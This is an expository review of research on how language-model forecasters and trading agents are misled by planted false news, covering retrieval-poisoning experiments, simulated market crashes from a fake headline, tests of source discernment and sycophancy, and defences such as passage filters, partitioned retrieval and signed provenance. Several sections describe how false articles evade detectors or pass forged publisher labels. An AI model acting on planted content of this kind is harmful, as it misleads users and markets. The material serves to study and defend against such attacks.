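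Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, found a larger effect in about 10,000 decisions on 15 US stocks. False information changed 62% of the decisions of an agent based on GPT-4o mini, an older and cheaper model, while 150 repeated decisions without false information produced no changes. In a smaller test using five of the strongest attacks, GPT-5 changed 45% of its decisions, about the same share as GPT-4o.

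In some of their tests, the decision barely moved:

- False news about one company changed decisions about another only 7% of the time. The agent could check which company a report was about, even though it couldn't check whether the report was true.
- A cautious trading mode cut the average rate of change from 70% to 28%. On three stocks that the agent would otherwise have left alone, the rate fell to zero. On two that it was about to buy, it was still 70%.
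- When the agent already owned the stock, false news changed nothing. But it was about to sell anyway, so a report that told it to sell could not register as a change.
- GPT-5 did not act on false reports of a chief executive's arrest for two stocks it had no position in. For three that it held, the same reports often changed its decision.

Only the first of these is clearly a case of discounting false news in particular. Wang and Saxena did not test the cautious mode with true reports, so it may have traded less on any news, true or false.

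A false news item still changed every decision Wang and Saxena tested when they added 240 other headlines to the agent's feed. Those headlines were about the economy in general and did not contradict the false claim. Genuine news had pushed the false item out of view in Zhang and Stadie's price questions, but that could not happen here because the agent read its whole feed.

Profit or loss was a poor measure of the damage, much as accuracy was for forecasts, because a falsifier could choose the agent's trades without making the account lose money. A single false item barely changed an account's final value, because one trade mattered less than ordinary price movements. When false news pushed the agent to buy throughout a two-month period, the average $10,000 account ended $1,309 better off, mostly because one stock happened to rise sharply, but the largest fall along the way was 7.9 percentage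 points deeper.

Many agents reading the same article can do more harm than one. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave three newer models a fake headline, and all three sold their entire holding. They did the same after reading a fake press release that fooled human investors in 2000 and cut the value of the technology company Emulex by $2.2 billion in 16 minutes. Selling doesn't prove that a model fully believed the report, since a trader who thinks it only fairly likely to be true may still want to sell.

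In a simulated market with 400 agents that traded like these models, one fake headline caused a crash in every run. Each agent sold everything at once, all within the same decision cycle. To a forecaster that uses prices, the sales would look like 400 independent judgements that the company was in trouble, although they all came from one false headline. The trading pause used by US exchanges did not trigger in any of 300 runs with the headline, but automatic halts and strict loss limits outside the language model prevented the crashes.

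## How language models weigh sources and exaggerated claims

Lu and Zhang's experiments did not settle how a model treats a claim when it is told the source. Other researchers have tested this. Most used questions of fact instead of forecasts, because it is easier to judge whether a model should have changed its answer when the correct answer is known.

### Reliable and unreliable news sites

Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models questions with numerical answers, such as a country's ratio of teachers to pupils in 1984. They then told each model that a named news site gave a certain answer, and asked again. The site's answer was the true figure multiplied by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3. The 132 sites were real and varied in popularity and in reliability, as measured by a combination of existing ratings. The experiment included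 nearly 670,000 trials.

Two rank correlations, each between −1 and 1, summarise how well a model chose when to move:

source discernment = correlation of |new answer − old answer| with the site's reliability

truth discernment = correlation of |new answer − old answer| with |old answer − truth| − |claim − truth|

The last expression measures how much the model's answer would improve if it adopted the claim. Suppose a factory's true load is 500 kilowatts and the model first answers 700. Adopting a claim of 500 would bring the answer 200 kilowatts closer to the true load, while adopting a claim of 1,000 would put it 300 kilowatts further away. A model with high truth discernment moves its answer further toward the claim of 500 than toward the claim of 1,000.

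| Model | Source discernment | Truth discernment | Correct answers kept after a false claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.03 | −0.25 | 53% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.03 | 0.16 | 56% |
| GPT-4o | 0.06 | 0.08 | 87% |
| GPT-5 | 0.03 | 0.22 | 92% |

No model scored above 0.06 for source discernment. Across all models, the size of the change in an answer correlated weakly with the site's popularity (0.07) and even less with its reliability (0.03). When Ashkinaze and colleagues compared two sites making the same claim about the same question, models changed their answers more for the more reliable site 51% or 52% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. That figure counts ties as half, and models left their answers unchanged in 48% of trials, so it slightly understates any difference in the remaining cases.

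Larger and newer models had better truth discernment but no better source discernment. The newest model in the test, GPT-5, dates from 2025.

Part of the problem is that the models' answers did not reflect how well they could judge the sites. When prompted to rate each site's reliability before answering, the models gave ratings that had a correlation of 0.41 with the real ones. The same prompt told them to adjust their answers more for reliable sites, but source discernment reached only 0.09. It was 0.46 when measured against the models' own ratings, so their answers followed those ratings only loosely.

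Prompting a model to check whether its first answer was right helped it keep correct answers, and prompting it to reason step by step improved truth discernment. Describing the task as Bayesian updating improved source discernment but made models change their answers too much, including correct ones.

Models show clearer preferences when two kinds of source contradict each other. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 open-weight models conflicting claims about invented people, places and organisations, so the models could not rely on prior knowledge. Most models preferred government agencies to newspapers, and both to private individuals and social media accounts. They also preferred newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers. Repeating the less credible source's claim could reverse these preferences.

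This is a kind of discounting by source, but it would be easy to exploit. Schuster and colleagues invented the newspapers in the experiment by combining typical newspaper names with fictional places, and the models still preferred these papers to individuals as sources. Someone who plants a false story could get the same advantage by giving a new website a name that sounds like a local paper.

### When the prompt states how accurate the source is

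A model may not know how reliable a news site is, but an experimenter can state a source's reliability in the prompt. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026) did this in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* with two small models, Qwen 3.5-2B and Gemma 4-E2B. The models answered four-option questions after reading which option a predictor had chosen. The prompt also gave the predictor's accuracy, r, and specified that its wrong answers were chosen at random from the three incorrect options.

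The warranted change follows from the log-odds rule for yes-or-no questions, except that the predictor's errors are now spread over three options. It picks the right answer with probability r and any particular wrong one with probability (1 − r)/3, so its choice should change the log-odds of that option by:

log(3r / (1 − r))

At 25% accuracy, the predictor does no better than chance, so its choice should not affect the model's answer. Below 25%, the model should treat that choice as less likely, and at 0% it should rule it out.

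| Stated accuracy | Warranted change in log-odds | Qwen | Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | option ruled out | +2.00 | +1.72 |
| 5% | −1.85 | +2.53 | +1.52 |
| 25% | 0 | +2.70 | +1.59 |
| 50% | +1.10 | +2.89 | +1.61 |
| 95% | +4.04 | +3.99 | +1.91 |

Without a predictor, Qwen and Gemma each chose the option in question about 49% of the time. When a predictor that was supposedly never right chose it, Qwen chose it 79% of the time and Gemma 73%. This is a clear case of corrupted updating, because the prompt contained everything the models needed to work out the right response.

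Qwen's response would have looked almost perfect if it had been tested only with a 95% accurate predictor. Gemma's response hardly depended on the stated accuracy, so it moved too far for bad predictors and not far enough for good ones.

Both models moved away from an option when told that a professor thought it was wrong, but they did not infer such a denial from a low accuracy figure. Describing the source as a malicious actor trying to mislead reduced the change to about +0.44 in each model, compared with more than +2 when the source was the user's dog. A change of +0.44 still raises a probability of 10% to about 15%. In another test, a warning that a retrieved excerpt was untrusted roughly halved the hint's effect in most cases but never removed it.

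Guo and colleagues used small models because they needed up to 500 answers per question in each condition. Larger models respond more sensibly to a source's stated accuracy, at least in direction. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) tested Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 on questions the models had already answered correctly. A source then endorsed a wrong answer, and the prompt gave the source's accuracy as 20%, 50% or 90%. All four models adopted the wrong answer more often as the stated accuracy rose.

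The questions came from a benchmark with up to ten options, where random guesses are right about 10% of the time, so even the 20% source deserved some weight. The result therefore doesn't show that larger models would reject a source that is worse than guessing. It also doesn't show that the models moved by the right amount, which depends on how confident they were beforehand.

### "Someone said that"

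News reports rarely come with an accuracy figure, but their wording often indicates whether a claim is second-hand. In *Hearsay or Fact?*, Jhang (2026) measured how much such wording affects language models' estimates. The models first estimated how likely a statement about an everyday scene was to be true, then received one new piece of information, introduced either as something they had learned or with the words "Someone said that". For example, wet ground suggests rain, but less so if there is a water festival nearby.

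Jhang tested 15 setups, mostly different models. Information presented as fact moved the estimates in the expected direction by an average of 16.1 to 28.9 percentage points. Adding "Someone said that" reduced this movement by a statistically reliable 2.0 to 8.9 points in 13 of the setups, with no clear reduction in the other two.

With GPT-6.1 Sol, the average movement fell from 25.3 points to 19.9, or 79% of its former size. If false reports carry no information about the statement, this reduction is correct when 79% of such reports are true. Assuming that rate may be reasonable for casual remarks about everyday scenes but may be far too trusting for anonymous posts about a company's shares. Jhang does not say how large the movement should be, because the data specified only the right direction.

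The reduction was also uneven. GPT-6.1 Sol moved 33% less on second-hand information that made a statement less likely, but only 10% less on information that made it more likely. OLMo-2, an older open model, did the opposite. A discount for unreliable sources should normally apply to both kinds of information, so something other than reliability probably affected the estimates. Jhang noticed this pattern only after seeing the results, so it needs a separate test.

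### Impossible statistics

Sometimes a claim contains evidence against itself. Suppose an analyst surveys 2,400 customers and reports that 75% stayed with the company, with a 95% confidence interval of 74.97% to 75.03%. A sample of that size gives an interval of about 73.3% to 76.7%. The reported interval would require about 8 million customers, so the analyst has made a serious error or invented the figures.

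In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) tested whether six models detect implausible statistics. The test cases included a marketing trial with an impossibly small p-value and a public health study with an implausibly high correlation. For each case, they first gave the models only the claim and asked for a statistical review.

The models found the impossible interval in at least 95% of reviews. Five of them found the implausible correlation in 75% to 97% of reviews, but GPT-5.4 found it in only 20%. No model found the marketing error in more than 23%, because this required working out the lowest p-value the trial could produce. Its 14 regions allowed only 3,432 groupings, so the p-value could not be below about 0.0003. The models also criticised every valid claim they reviewed, so the test counted only reviews that identified the specific flaw.

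Pradhan and Goley then put the same claim into a workplace discussion in which four sources gave conflicting estimates, and asked the model for its own estimate. They measured the influence of the source with the suspect statistics as follows:

source preference = (model's estimate − average of the other sources) / (that source's figure − average of the other sources)

Source preference is the weight a model gives one source, with the average of the other sources in place of a prior forecast. A score of 0 means that the model followed the others, and a score of 1 means that it adopted the source's figure. In one discussion, the other sources put customer retention at about 82% and the analyst put it at 49%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 noticed that the analyst's interval was suspiciously narrow but still estimated 52% to 55%, which is a source preference of 0.82 to 0.91.

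When the source disagreed with all the others, its influence hardly depended on whether its statistics were possible. Claude Opus 4.5's score was 0.68 with valid statistics and 0.67 with impossible ones. Across the models, adding impossible statistics to a sound description of methods increased the source's influence about 74% as much as adding valid ones did.

When Pradhan and Goley asked which source was most credible, without asking for an estimate, the models chose the one with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, so the effect was not simply a preference for precise numbers. In the customer-retention discussions, five models expressed doubt about the interval in only 12% to 29% of their written reasoning. Even when they did, they still endorsed the source between about half and three quarters of the time.

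### Telling a model to be sceptical

A general instruction to evaluate all the sources critically made little difference. Pradhan and Goley also tried telling the model to verify that each source's statistics were consistent, and giving it a checklist of the exact checks needed, such as whether a confidence interval was too narrow. The table shows the source preference in each case.

| Model | Impossible: no instruction | Impossible: verify | Impossible: checklist | Valid: no instruction | Valid: verify | Valid: checklist |
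|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.67 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.19 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.42 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.52 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.48 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |
| OLMo 3.1 Think | 0.65 | 0.46 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.81 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.48 |

When instructed to verify, five of the six models became more sceptical of impossible and valid statistics alike. Sonnet's score, for example, fell by 0.15 for impossible statistics and by 0.17 for valid ones. Opus was the exception. Its score fell by 0.24 for impossible statistics and by 0.05 for valid ones.

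The checklist widened the gap between the scores for valid and impossible statistics in every model, although Pradhan and Goley describe its effect as blanket scepticism too. For GPT-5.4, the gap grew from 0.10 to 0.28, and the score for valid statistics hardly fell. The discounting was therefore partly selective, but the checklist also considerably reduced the influence of valid sources with Opus and Sonnet, and increased the influence of impossible statistics with OLMo and Qwen. The checklist is also unrealistic, because whoever writes it must know in advance which errors to look for.

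Telling models to resist the user's opinions has a similar side effect. Shapira and colleagues used prompts that warned models against deferring to the user but mentioned no other source. The models then followed not only users less often, but also experts, textbooks and tool results. The two reductions had a correlation of 0.87 across the four leading models.

Models differ in the same way without a warning. Claude Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's suggestion 27% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figures were 78% and 98%. On half of these questions, the model's first answer was wrong and the suggestion was right, so Opus 5 also missed many useful corrections. A test that used only false suggestions would have made Opus 5 look like the better judge of evidence.

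### How exaggerated the claim is

A forecaster could also discount a claim because of its size. Wu, Wu and Zou reported in *ClashEval* (2024) that the further an altered figure was from the truth, the less likely models were to adopt it. A rational forecaster would respond similarly to a distributor that sometimes invents its reports.

The results from Ashkinaze and colleagues don't show whether newer models still respond this way, because their scores combine small and large alterations. Truth discernment is also hard to interpret because it penalises a model that ignores the size of an alteration. Suppose a model correctly answers 500 and always moves halfway to any claim. It moves by 250 for a claim of 1,000 and by 500 for a claim of 1,500, so it moves further for the worse claim. On questions it answered correctly, such a model would have a truth discernment of −1. When its first answer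 is wrong, the same behaviour can produce a positive score. An overall score near zero could therefore come from a model that resists extreme claims to some extent.

Even if the 2024 finding still holds, it offers limited protection against inflated figures. A model that rejects a report of 300 megawatts may accept one of 120 when the true figure is 100, and a source that wants to be believed will choose the smaller exaggeration. A model also needs a rough estimate of the true figure to recognise an extreme one. Its estimate may be good for last year's electricity demand but poor for the number of orders a new company should have.

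### Why models follow doubtful claims

One possible cause is training that rewards models for using whatever is in the prompt. Guo and colleagues showed that this could happen in a small artificial model. They first trained it to ignore hints from an uninformative source and respond moderately to hints from an informative one, then rewarded it equally for following either. Afterwards, it moved substantially towards the uninformative source's hints, though still less than towards the informative source's. The researchers could not inspect how the real models were trained, so they present this only as a candidate explanation.

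Work on larger models supports a related idea, that much of this behaviour comes from a general tendency to use new information. When Shapira and colleagues told models that only a private grader would see their answers, the models followed the user's false beliefs about as often as before, so a wish to please the user can't be the whole explanation. They also removed 1,000 weights, chosen only for their role in deference to users, from two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. This made the models less responsive to reliable sources as well, while their general abilities stayed largely intact. If both behaviours depend on the same mechanism, that would explain why warnings tend to reduce both.

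Pradhan and Goley's explanation is that models judge sources by their writing style. Published statistics are nearly always consistent with each other, so a model trained on published text can learn that a competent description of methods indicates a good source without learning to check the numbers. The researchers looked for signs of this in the internal activity of two open models. When a model read a claim alone, they could tell from this activity whether the statistics were valid. When it read the claim among several sources, they could still tell whether the methods sounded appropriate, but not whether the statistics were valid. The explanation fits the results on impossible statistics well, but it can't account for why Qwen and Gemma followed a predictor that was never right, because the predictor's hints contained no analysis.

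A third explanation is that models cannot check events that happened after their training ended. No experiment here tests this directly, but Ashkinaze and colleagues found that models made better use of outside claims on subjects where their own answers were already accurate. The correlation was 0.58 across 65 combinations of model and question set. Forecasters often lack that prior knowledge, since they search for news to learn what has happened.

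A model's training cutoff can explain why it accepts an invented factory closure, but not why it fails on impossible statistics or a stated accuracy of 0%. In those cases, the prompt supplied the evidence the model needed, so newer training data would not be enough to correct the failures.

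## Screening and dividing what a language-model forecaster reads

Warnings in the prompt tend to make a model discount good and bad sources together, so developers have also tried to control which articles reach the forecasting step. They can remove suspicious articles, or divide the articles among several forecasts so that a false article affects only some of the forecasts. Zhang and Stadie tested both approaches with Gemini 3.7 Flash, GPT-5.6 and GLM-5.3 Flash.

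### Asking a model which passages are false

Passage filtering adds a step between the search and the forecast. The search returns five passages. The forecasting model processes each one separately, along with the date, and labels it as fabricated or not. The program drops the passages labeled fabricated, and the same model forecasts from the rest. In 5% of cases no passage was left, so the model forecast from the question alone.

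The filter removed 99.7% of the false articles and cut the reversal rate from 74% to 23%, close to the rate when a search never finds the article. But it also removed 34% of genuine passages, and 47% of the genuine new articles that Zhang and Stadie added as a control. A model can't check reports of events after its training ended, so it can judge only whether they seem plausible, and true reports of recent events look much like invented ones.

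That judgement can be systematically wrong. In *Detecting and Explaining Fake News Short Videos with Multimodal Content* (2026), a model that judged videos by content alone was too sceptical of unusual but real events. Lai (2026), in *Are LLMs More Skeptical of Entertainment News?*, found that GPT-5.2 called genuine entertainment news fake 8.8 percentage points more often than genuine hard news. The gap was 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2, while Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash had no comparable gap. A filter built on either of the first two models would discard a larger share of true entertainment news than of true hard news.

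A verdict of "fabricated" is weak evidence that a passage is false. False passages received it 99.7% of the time and genuine ones 34% of the time, so it multiplies the odds that a passage is false by about 2.9. If one passage in a hundred is false, a passage that the filter removes still has about a 97% chance of being genuine. The filter removes these passages altogether, when the forecaster should only give them slightly less weight.

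When Zhang and Stadie told the models that exactly one of the five passages was false, the models did better, identifying the false passage 94% of the time. But a forecaster in real use doesn't know how many passages are false.

A yes-or-no question also gives the model no way to answer that it can't tell. *LiveFact* (Xu, Jin and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for detecting fake news, allows a third answer, "ambiguous". Human reviewers judged that 694 of 4,392 claims about news events could be settled with evidence from at least three days before the event, and 2,794 with evidence up to the day itself. A filter with a third answer could keep an unsettled passage and mark it as uncertain for the forecaster, but Zhang and Stadie did not test one.

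### Splitting the archive between runs

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced a defence called RobustRAG. It divides the retrieved passages into groups, gets an answer from each group, and combines the answers in a way that limits any one group's influence. On a set of questions about recent news, with no planted passages, RobustRAG answered 71% correctly and an ordinary system answered 69%. For 38% of the questions, RobustRAG could guarantee a correct answer against a limited number of false passages, whatever they contained, while the ordinary system could guarantee none. The method can work only if useful genuine passages outnumber false ones.

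Zhang and Stadie's version, called partitioned retrieval, splits the whole archive into eight parts. Each of eight runs searches only its own part, and the system reports the median of their forecasts. Suppose the question is whether a factory will close this year, and any run that reads a report of the closure forecasts 90%.

| Runs that read the report | The eight forecasts (%) | Median |
|---|---|---|
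| 0 | 7, 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13 | 10% |
| 1 | 8, 9, 10, 10, 11, 12, 13, 90 | 10.5% |
| 4 | 10, 11, 12, 13, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 51.5% |
| 5 | 11, 12, 13, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90 | 90% |

A single report, whether false or genuine, hardly changes the median of the parts' forecasts, although five are enough to determine it. If the single report is the company's own legal filing, the forecast should rise to 90%, but the median stays at 10.5%. Major news usually reaches most of the parts because it appears in many articles, while an exclusive doesn't. Partitioning cut the response to a genuine new article by about a third.

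The reversal rate was 82% when all eight runs read the false article and 14% when only one did. This comparison is the most favourable possible for partitioning. When the systems did their own searches on ForecastBench questions, the reversal rate fell only from 22% with a single search to 14% with partitioning. Four differently framed reports of the same invented event raised the rate with partitioning from 15% to 38%, about the same as the 33% without partitioning.

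Partitioning the archive also requires control of the search index, which a system that searches the open web doesn't have. Lu and Zhang tested a version that divides the articles after the search, as RobustRAG does. It makes one forecast from each article and one without any article, then takes the median. A web-searching system could use it, though it suits a fixed list of articles better than agents that choose each search after reading the previous results. With five false articles, this version reduced the share of forecasts that crossed 0.5 from 74% to 52%. With one false article, the share was 18%, not far above the 12% that crossed by chance.

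This version also improved the Brier score on unmanipulated news from 0.250 to 0.222. Lu and Zhang's forecaster had been raising its probability for almost any article on the subject, so responding less to all of them made it more accurate. The gain therefore doesn't show that the method can distinguish good articles from bad ones.

Another way to use agreement is to keep only articles that are consistent with each other. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) gets a separate answer from each document, marks the pairs of answers that contradict each other, and keeps the largest set of documents with no contradictions, favoring higher-ranked documents if there is a tie. The paper proves that this very probably excludes every false document if at most a fifth are false, the search returns enough documents, and the program rarely misjudges a contradiction. But if nine older articles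 imply that a factory will stay open and today's article reports its closure, the method would drop today's article whether or not it was true.

*GuardRAG* (2026) removes clusters of documents that look coordinated. However, genuine reports that agree closely can also look coordinated, and a few false documents may leave too weak a pattern to detect.

### Filtering by publisher, wording or relevance

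An allow-list admits articles only from approved publishers. Lu and Zhang kept the 2,000 most frequent of about 10,600 publishers in their archive. Five false articles from obscure sites then moved only 14% of forecasts across 0.5, and the Brier score on genuine news hardly changed. When the same articles carried the names of approved publishers, the share rose to 77%. The publisher's name was only a label attached to the text. Whoever posts an article can choose its label, so an unverified label is weak evidence of where the article came from.

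*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes a less strict method, which multiplies each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type of source. Established news gets 0.75, blogs 0.50 and unknown sources 0.35. A blog post with a similarity of 0.9 scores 0.45, so it ranks below a news article with a similarity of 0.7, which scores 0.525. The weights are assumptions about health information, not estimates from data. They affect which documents the model reads, but not how much those documents change its forecast.

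*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability* (2024) describes a system that comes closer to what Bayes' rule requires. It generates a separate answer from each source's documents, then takes a vote weighted by each source's estimated reliability. This method also depends on knowing each document's true source.

A text-likelihood filter screens articles by their wording rather than their label. It uses a language model to calculate how predictable each word is, because machine-written text is usually more predictable than human writing. With a threshold that discarded 5% of genuine articles, Lu and Zhang's filter caught all of their original false articles. After a simple change to how the false articles were generated, it caught only 31%, and those that got through still moved 67% of forecasts across 0.5. Zhang and Stadie drafted 230 false articles for prediction-market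 questions, and a similar detector could not distinguish 226 of them from genuine news.

Even a perfect detector of machine-written text would not separate false news from true, because, as *Prompt-Induced Linguistic Fingerprints for LLM-Generated Fake News Detection* (2025) points out, news organisations increasingly use language models too. *RAGSentinel* (2026) objects more generally that any filter based only on the surface of a text relies on features the attacker controls.

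Selecting articles more strictly for relevance can even help someone who falsifies articles. Five false articles moved 77% of forecasts across 0.5 for Lu and Zhang's stricter forecaster, compared with 74% for the basic one.

### The combined defence and its price

Partitioning fails when there are many false articles, and passage filtering fails when an article is mostly true. The filter removed only 35% of genuine articles in which Zhang and Stadie had altered one fact, although these reversed 32% of forecasts, compared with 74% for wholly invented articles. They therefore combined the two defences and ran the filter inside each of the eight parts. The table shows reversal rates when the systems did their own searches. Rerunning the undefended system with no false article reversed 9% of forecasts.

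| False articles in the archive | Partitioning alone | Partitioning and filter |
|---|---|---|
| One invented | 15% | 11% |
| Four invented, framed differently | 38% | 11% |
| Four versions of an altered genuine article | 17% | 7% |
| Sixteen versions of an altered genuine article | 26% | 18% |

The combination remained effective against four articles of either kind but was less effective against sixteen. The last row is based on only 42 questions, so the true rate could be much higher or lower.

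Each forecast took 48 model calls instead of one, and the filter discarded 39% of the genuine passages it read. Even when nobody had planted anything, the defences changed decisions about whether the forecast was up, down or too small to act on. Some decisions change whenever a system runs twice, so these changes should be compared with those from a plain re-run.

| Defence | Decisions changed with no false article | Changed by a plain re-run |
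|---|---|---|
| Passage filter | 27% | 18% |
| Partitioned retrieval | 21% | 9% |
| Both | 29% | 9% |

The combined defence itself therefore accounts for about 20 of the 29 percentage points. Many of the changes were towards inaction, with the share of forecasts too small to act on rising from 62% to 76%.

Zhang and Stadie found no measurable loss of accuracy, but their forecasts without the defense were about as accurate as coin tosses, so there was little accuracy to lose. Discarding 39% of the news could reduce accuracy on questions where news helps.

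The combined defence is partly selective, since it removes nearly all invented articles and keeps most genuine ones. But when false articles are rare, most of the articles it discards are genuine, and discarding those is blanket scepticism. Frankel and Kartik's argument for committing to a lower weight could justify some of this scepticism if it discouraged people from planting news, but these experiments did not test whether it does.

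Filters can do much better on questions with settled answers. In *TRIS*, Bin Munir, Ononto and colleagues (2026) combined three filters for factual questions. Adding the last one, which checks passages for consistency, cut the success rate of an attack designed to evade the filters from 32% to 15% and raised accuracy on unaltered documents by 18 points. It also added 16 to 19 seconds per question. Forecasters can't expect the same gain, because the answer to a forecasting question isn't yet in any document.

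### Signed provenance

A digital signature would solve the problem of forged labels, because only the holder of a publisher's key can produce it and anyone can check it. The main standard, C2PA, comes from a coalition that builds on work by Adobe, the BBC and Microsoft. The news industry's standards body, IPTC, keeps a list of publishers whose identity it has verified, but its *Media Provenance* page states that it makes no claims about whether their content is true. *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) similarly explains that a valid signature shows only which key signed a record and that nobody has changed it since.

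Neither signature checks nor an allow-list that included press-release wires would have stopped a fake press release in 2021 about a partnership between Walmart and the cryptocurrency litecoin. The release went out through a real wire, so the wire's signature would have been valid. Litecoin rose about 30% before Walmart denied the story.

A missing signature is even less informative. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that signing is optional and that screenshots and most uploads strip the record. In July 2026, IPTC's *Frequently Asked Questions on C2PA Content Credentials* (2026) still described media organisations as exploring the technology. Text has been harder to sign than pictures because C2PA's *Implementation Guidance* treats it as a format that can't hold an embedded record, so publishers must store the record separately. Newer software does embed records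 in text and web pages. For now, a forecaster that read only signed articles would miss most genuine news.

Neither Zhang and Stadie nor Lu and Zhang tested signatures, so they remain a proposal for forecasters. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists 64 papers mainly about attacks but only four mainly about protecting the document store or tracing errors back to it. Lu and Zhang argue that the program running the model, rather than the model itself, should enforce any source check, because their forecaster ignored publishers' names.

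### Independent corroboration

Both pairs of researchers also propose checking whether independent sources report the same event. Zhang and Stadie suggest a rule that discounts events reported by only one source, which would let the AIA Forecaster's supervising model act on the doubts it already records. The program would have to count near-copies as one source, or a falsifier could corroborate a false report by publishing copies of it. Nobody has measured how much genuine news such a rule would discard.

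How much a forecaster should discount an unconfirmed report depends on how long other outlets have had to report the same event. Suppose 10% of real factory closures get a second independent report within an hour and 80% within two days, while invented closures never get one. If a report starts with a 50% chance of being true and no other outlet follows, that chance should fall to 47% after an hour and 17% after two days.

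A model may not distinguish an unconfirmed report from a false one on its own. In the study of fake news videos, a model that searched for supporting evidence treated a lack of coverage as proof that an event had not happened. Lai recounts that in 2009 the celebrity news site TMZ reported Michael Jackson's death nearly an hour before the television networks confirmed it. A forecaster that required a second source would have ignored a true report for most of that hour.

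## Detecting unwarranted caution from a record of past forecasts

A forecaster that waits for a second source will sometimes react late to a true report, but one late reaction doesn't show that it waits too long. Too much caution produces a pattern in the errors over many forecasts. Anyone with the past forecasts and outcomes can look for that pattern without seeing the model or the data it received.

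### Comparing forecasts with outcomes

Average accuracy is a poor guide, since Zhang and Stadie's forecasters followed false articles without becoming less accurate overall. A better method comes from Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, who fitted a straight line that predicts the outcome from the forecast:

outcome = a + b × forecast + error

If the forecasts are right on average at every level, the intercept a is 0 and the slope b is 1. The forecasts varied too little if the slope is above 1 and too much if it is below 1.

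Suppose an electricity company forecasts demand of 90, 95, 105 and 110 megawatts on four days, and actual demand is 84, 92, 106 and 118. Forecasts and outcomes both average 100, so there is no bias. The fitted line is −64 + 1.64 × forecast, which means that whenever the company raised its forecast by 10 megawatts, demand rose by about 16. Mincer and Zarnowitz split the mean squared error into three parts:

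mean squared error = bias² + (1 − b)² × variance of forecasts + remaining variance

27.5 = 0 + 25.6 + 1.9

Nearly all the error comes from forecasts that moved too little. The company could correct a forecast of 110 to about 116 (−64 + 1.64 × 110), but four days are far too few to rely on.

The intercept of −64 does not mean the forecasts are biased. *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?* (2025) explains that an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 are sufficient for unbiased forecasts. Forecasts with other values are also unbiased if the fitted line returns the average forecast unchanged. Here the average forecast is 100, and the line gives 100 at that point.

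The table applies the regression to errors from earlier examples, ignoring all other sources of error.

| Forecaster | Fitted line | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Learned from a poor thermometer, now has an accurate one | −100 + 2 × forecast | Right on average, varies too little |
| Still corrects for 20% inflation that has stopped | 0 + 1.2 × forecast | Too low at every level |
| Believes reports inflated by 20% | 0 + 0.83 × forecast | Too high at every level |
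| Believes reports with a fixed 20 megawatts added | −20 + 1 × forecast | Too high by the same amount |

Mincer and Zarnowitz found slopes below 1 in every set of business forecasts they fitted. For US spending on plant and equipment from 1953 to 1962, the fitted line was spending = 13.3 + 0.605 × forecast, in billions of dollars, so a forecast of 40 implied spending of about 37.5. Excess variation in the forecasts accounted for 44% of their mean squared error, although this estimate is based on only ten forecasts.

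A slope of 1 doesn't show that a forecaster treats a particular source properly, because a company that forecasts well from the weather can have a slope of 1 while ignoring its distributor. To test for that, the company can regress its forecast errors on the distributor's reports. If the warranted weight on a report is 0.5 and the company uses 0.2, its error will rise by 0.3 megawatts for every megawatt by which the report exceeds the prior forecast. Running this regression separately for each type of source can reveal blanket scepticism, which would appear as underreaction to legal filings, for example, but not to unknown websites.

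Even a clear underreaction may be rational. In Frankel and Kartik's model, the forecaster that commits to the best weight deliberately responds less than the data warrants, to discourage exaggeration, and so has a slope of about 1.3.

### When a biased forecast is rational

Suppose that each megawatt by which the forecast is too high costs the company three times as much as each megawatt by which it is too low. Raising the forecast by one megawatt then saves one unit of cost if demand turns out higher, and adds three units if demand turns out lower. With F as the probability that demand falls below the forecast, the two balance when:

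1 × (1 − F) = 3 × F, so F = 1/4

The best forecast is the 25th percentile, which is about 93.3 megawatts if demand is normally distributed with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 10. Outcomes will then average 6.7 megawatts above the forecasts, so the regression will show a bias even though the company has made no mistake.

This rational bias grows when the company's data becomes less reliable. If the standard deviation rises to 20, the best forecast falls to 86.5, even though expected demand is still 100.

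Elliott, Komunjer and Timmermann (2005), in *Biases in Macroeconomic Forecasts*, use forecast errors to infer the costs that would make the forecasts rational. If costs are proportional to the size of the error, this mostly involves counting the outcomes on each side of the forecast. When 25 of 100 outcomes fall below the forecast and 75 fall above it, the implied cost ratio is 3 to 1, meaning that forecasting too high costs three times as much as forecasting too low by the same amount. If costs rise with the square of the error, the ratio is the sum of the errors where the forecast was too low divided by the sum where it was too high.

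Some ratio between the cost of forecasting too high and the cost of forecasting too low will nearly always explain an average bias, so the test also requires the same ratio to fit whatever the forecaster knew at the time. Suppose that outcomes fell below the company's forecast on only 5 of the 50 days when the distributor reported high demand, but on 20 of the other 50 days. These counts imply ratios of 9 to 1 and 1.5 to 1. Unless the company's costs really change with the distributor's reports, its forecasts probably respond too little to reports of high demand.

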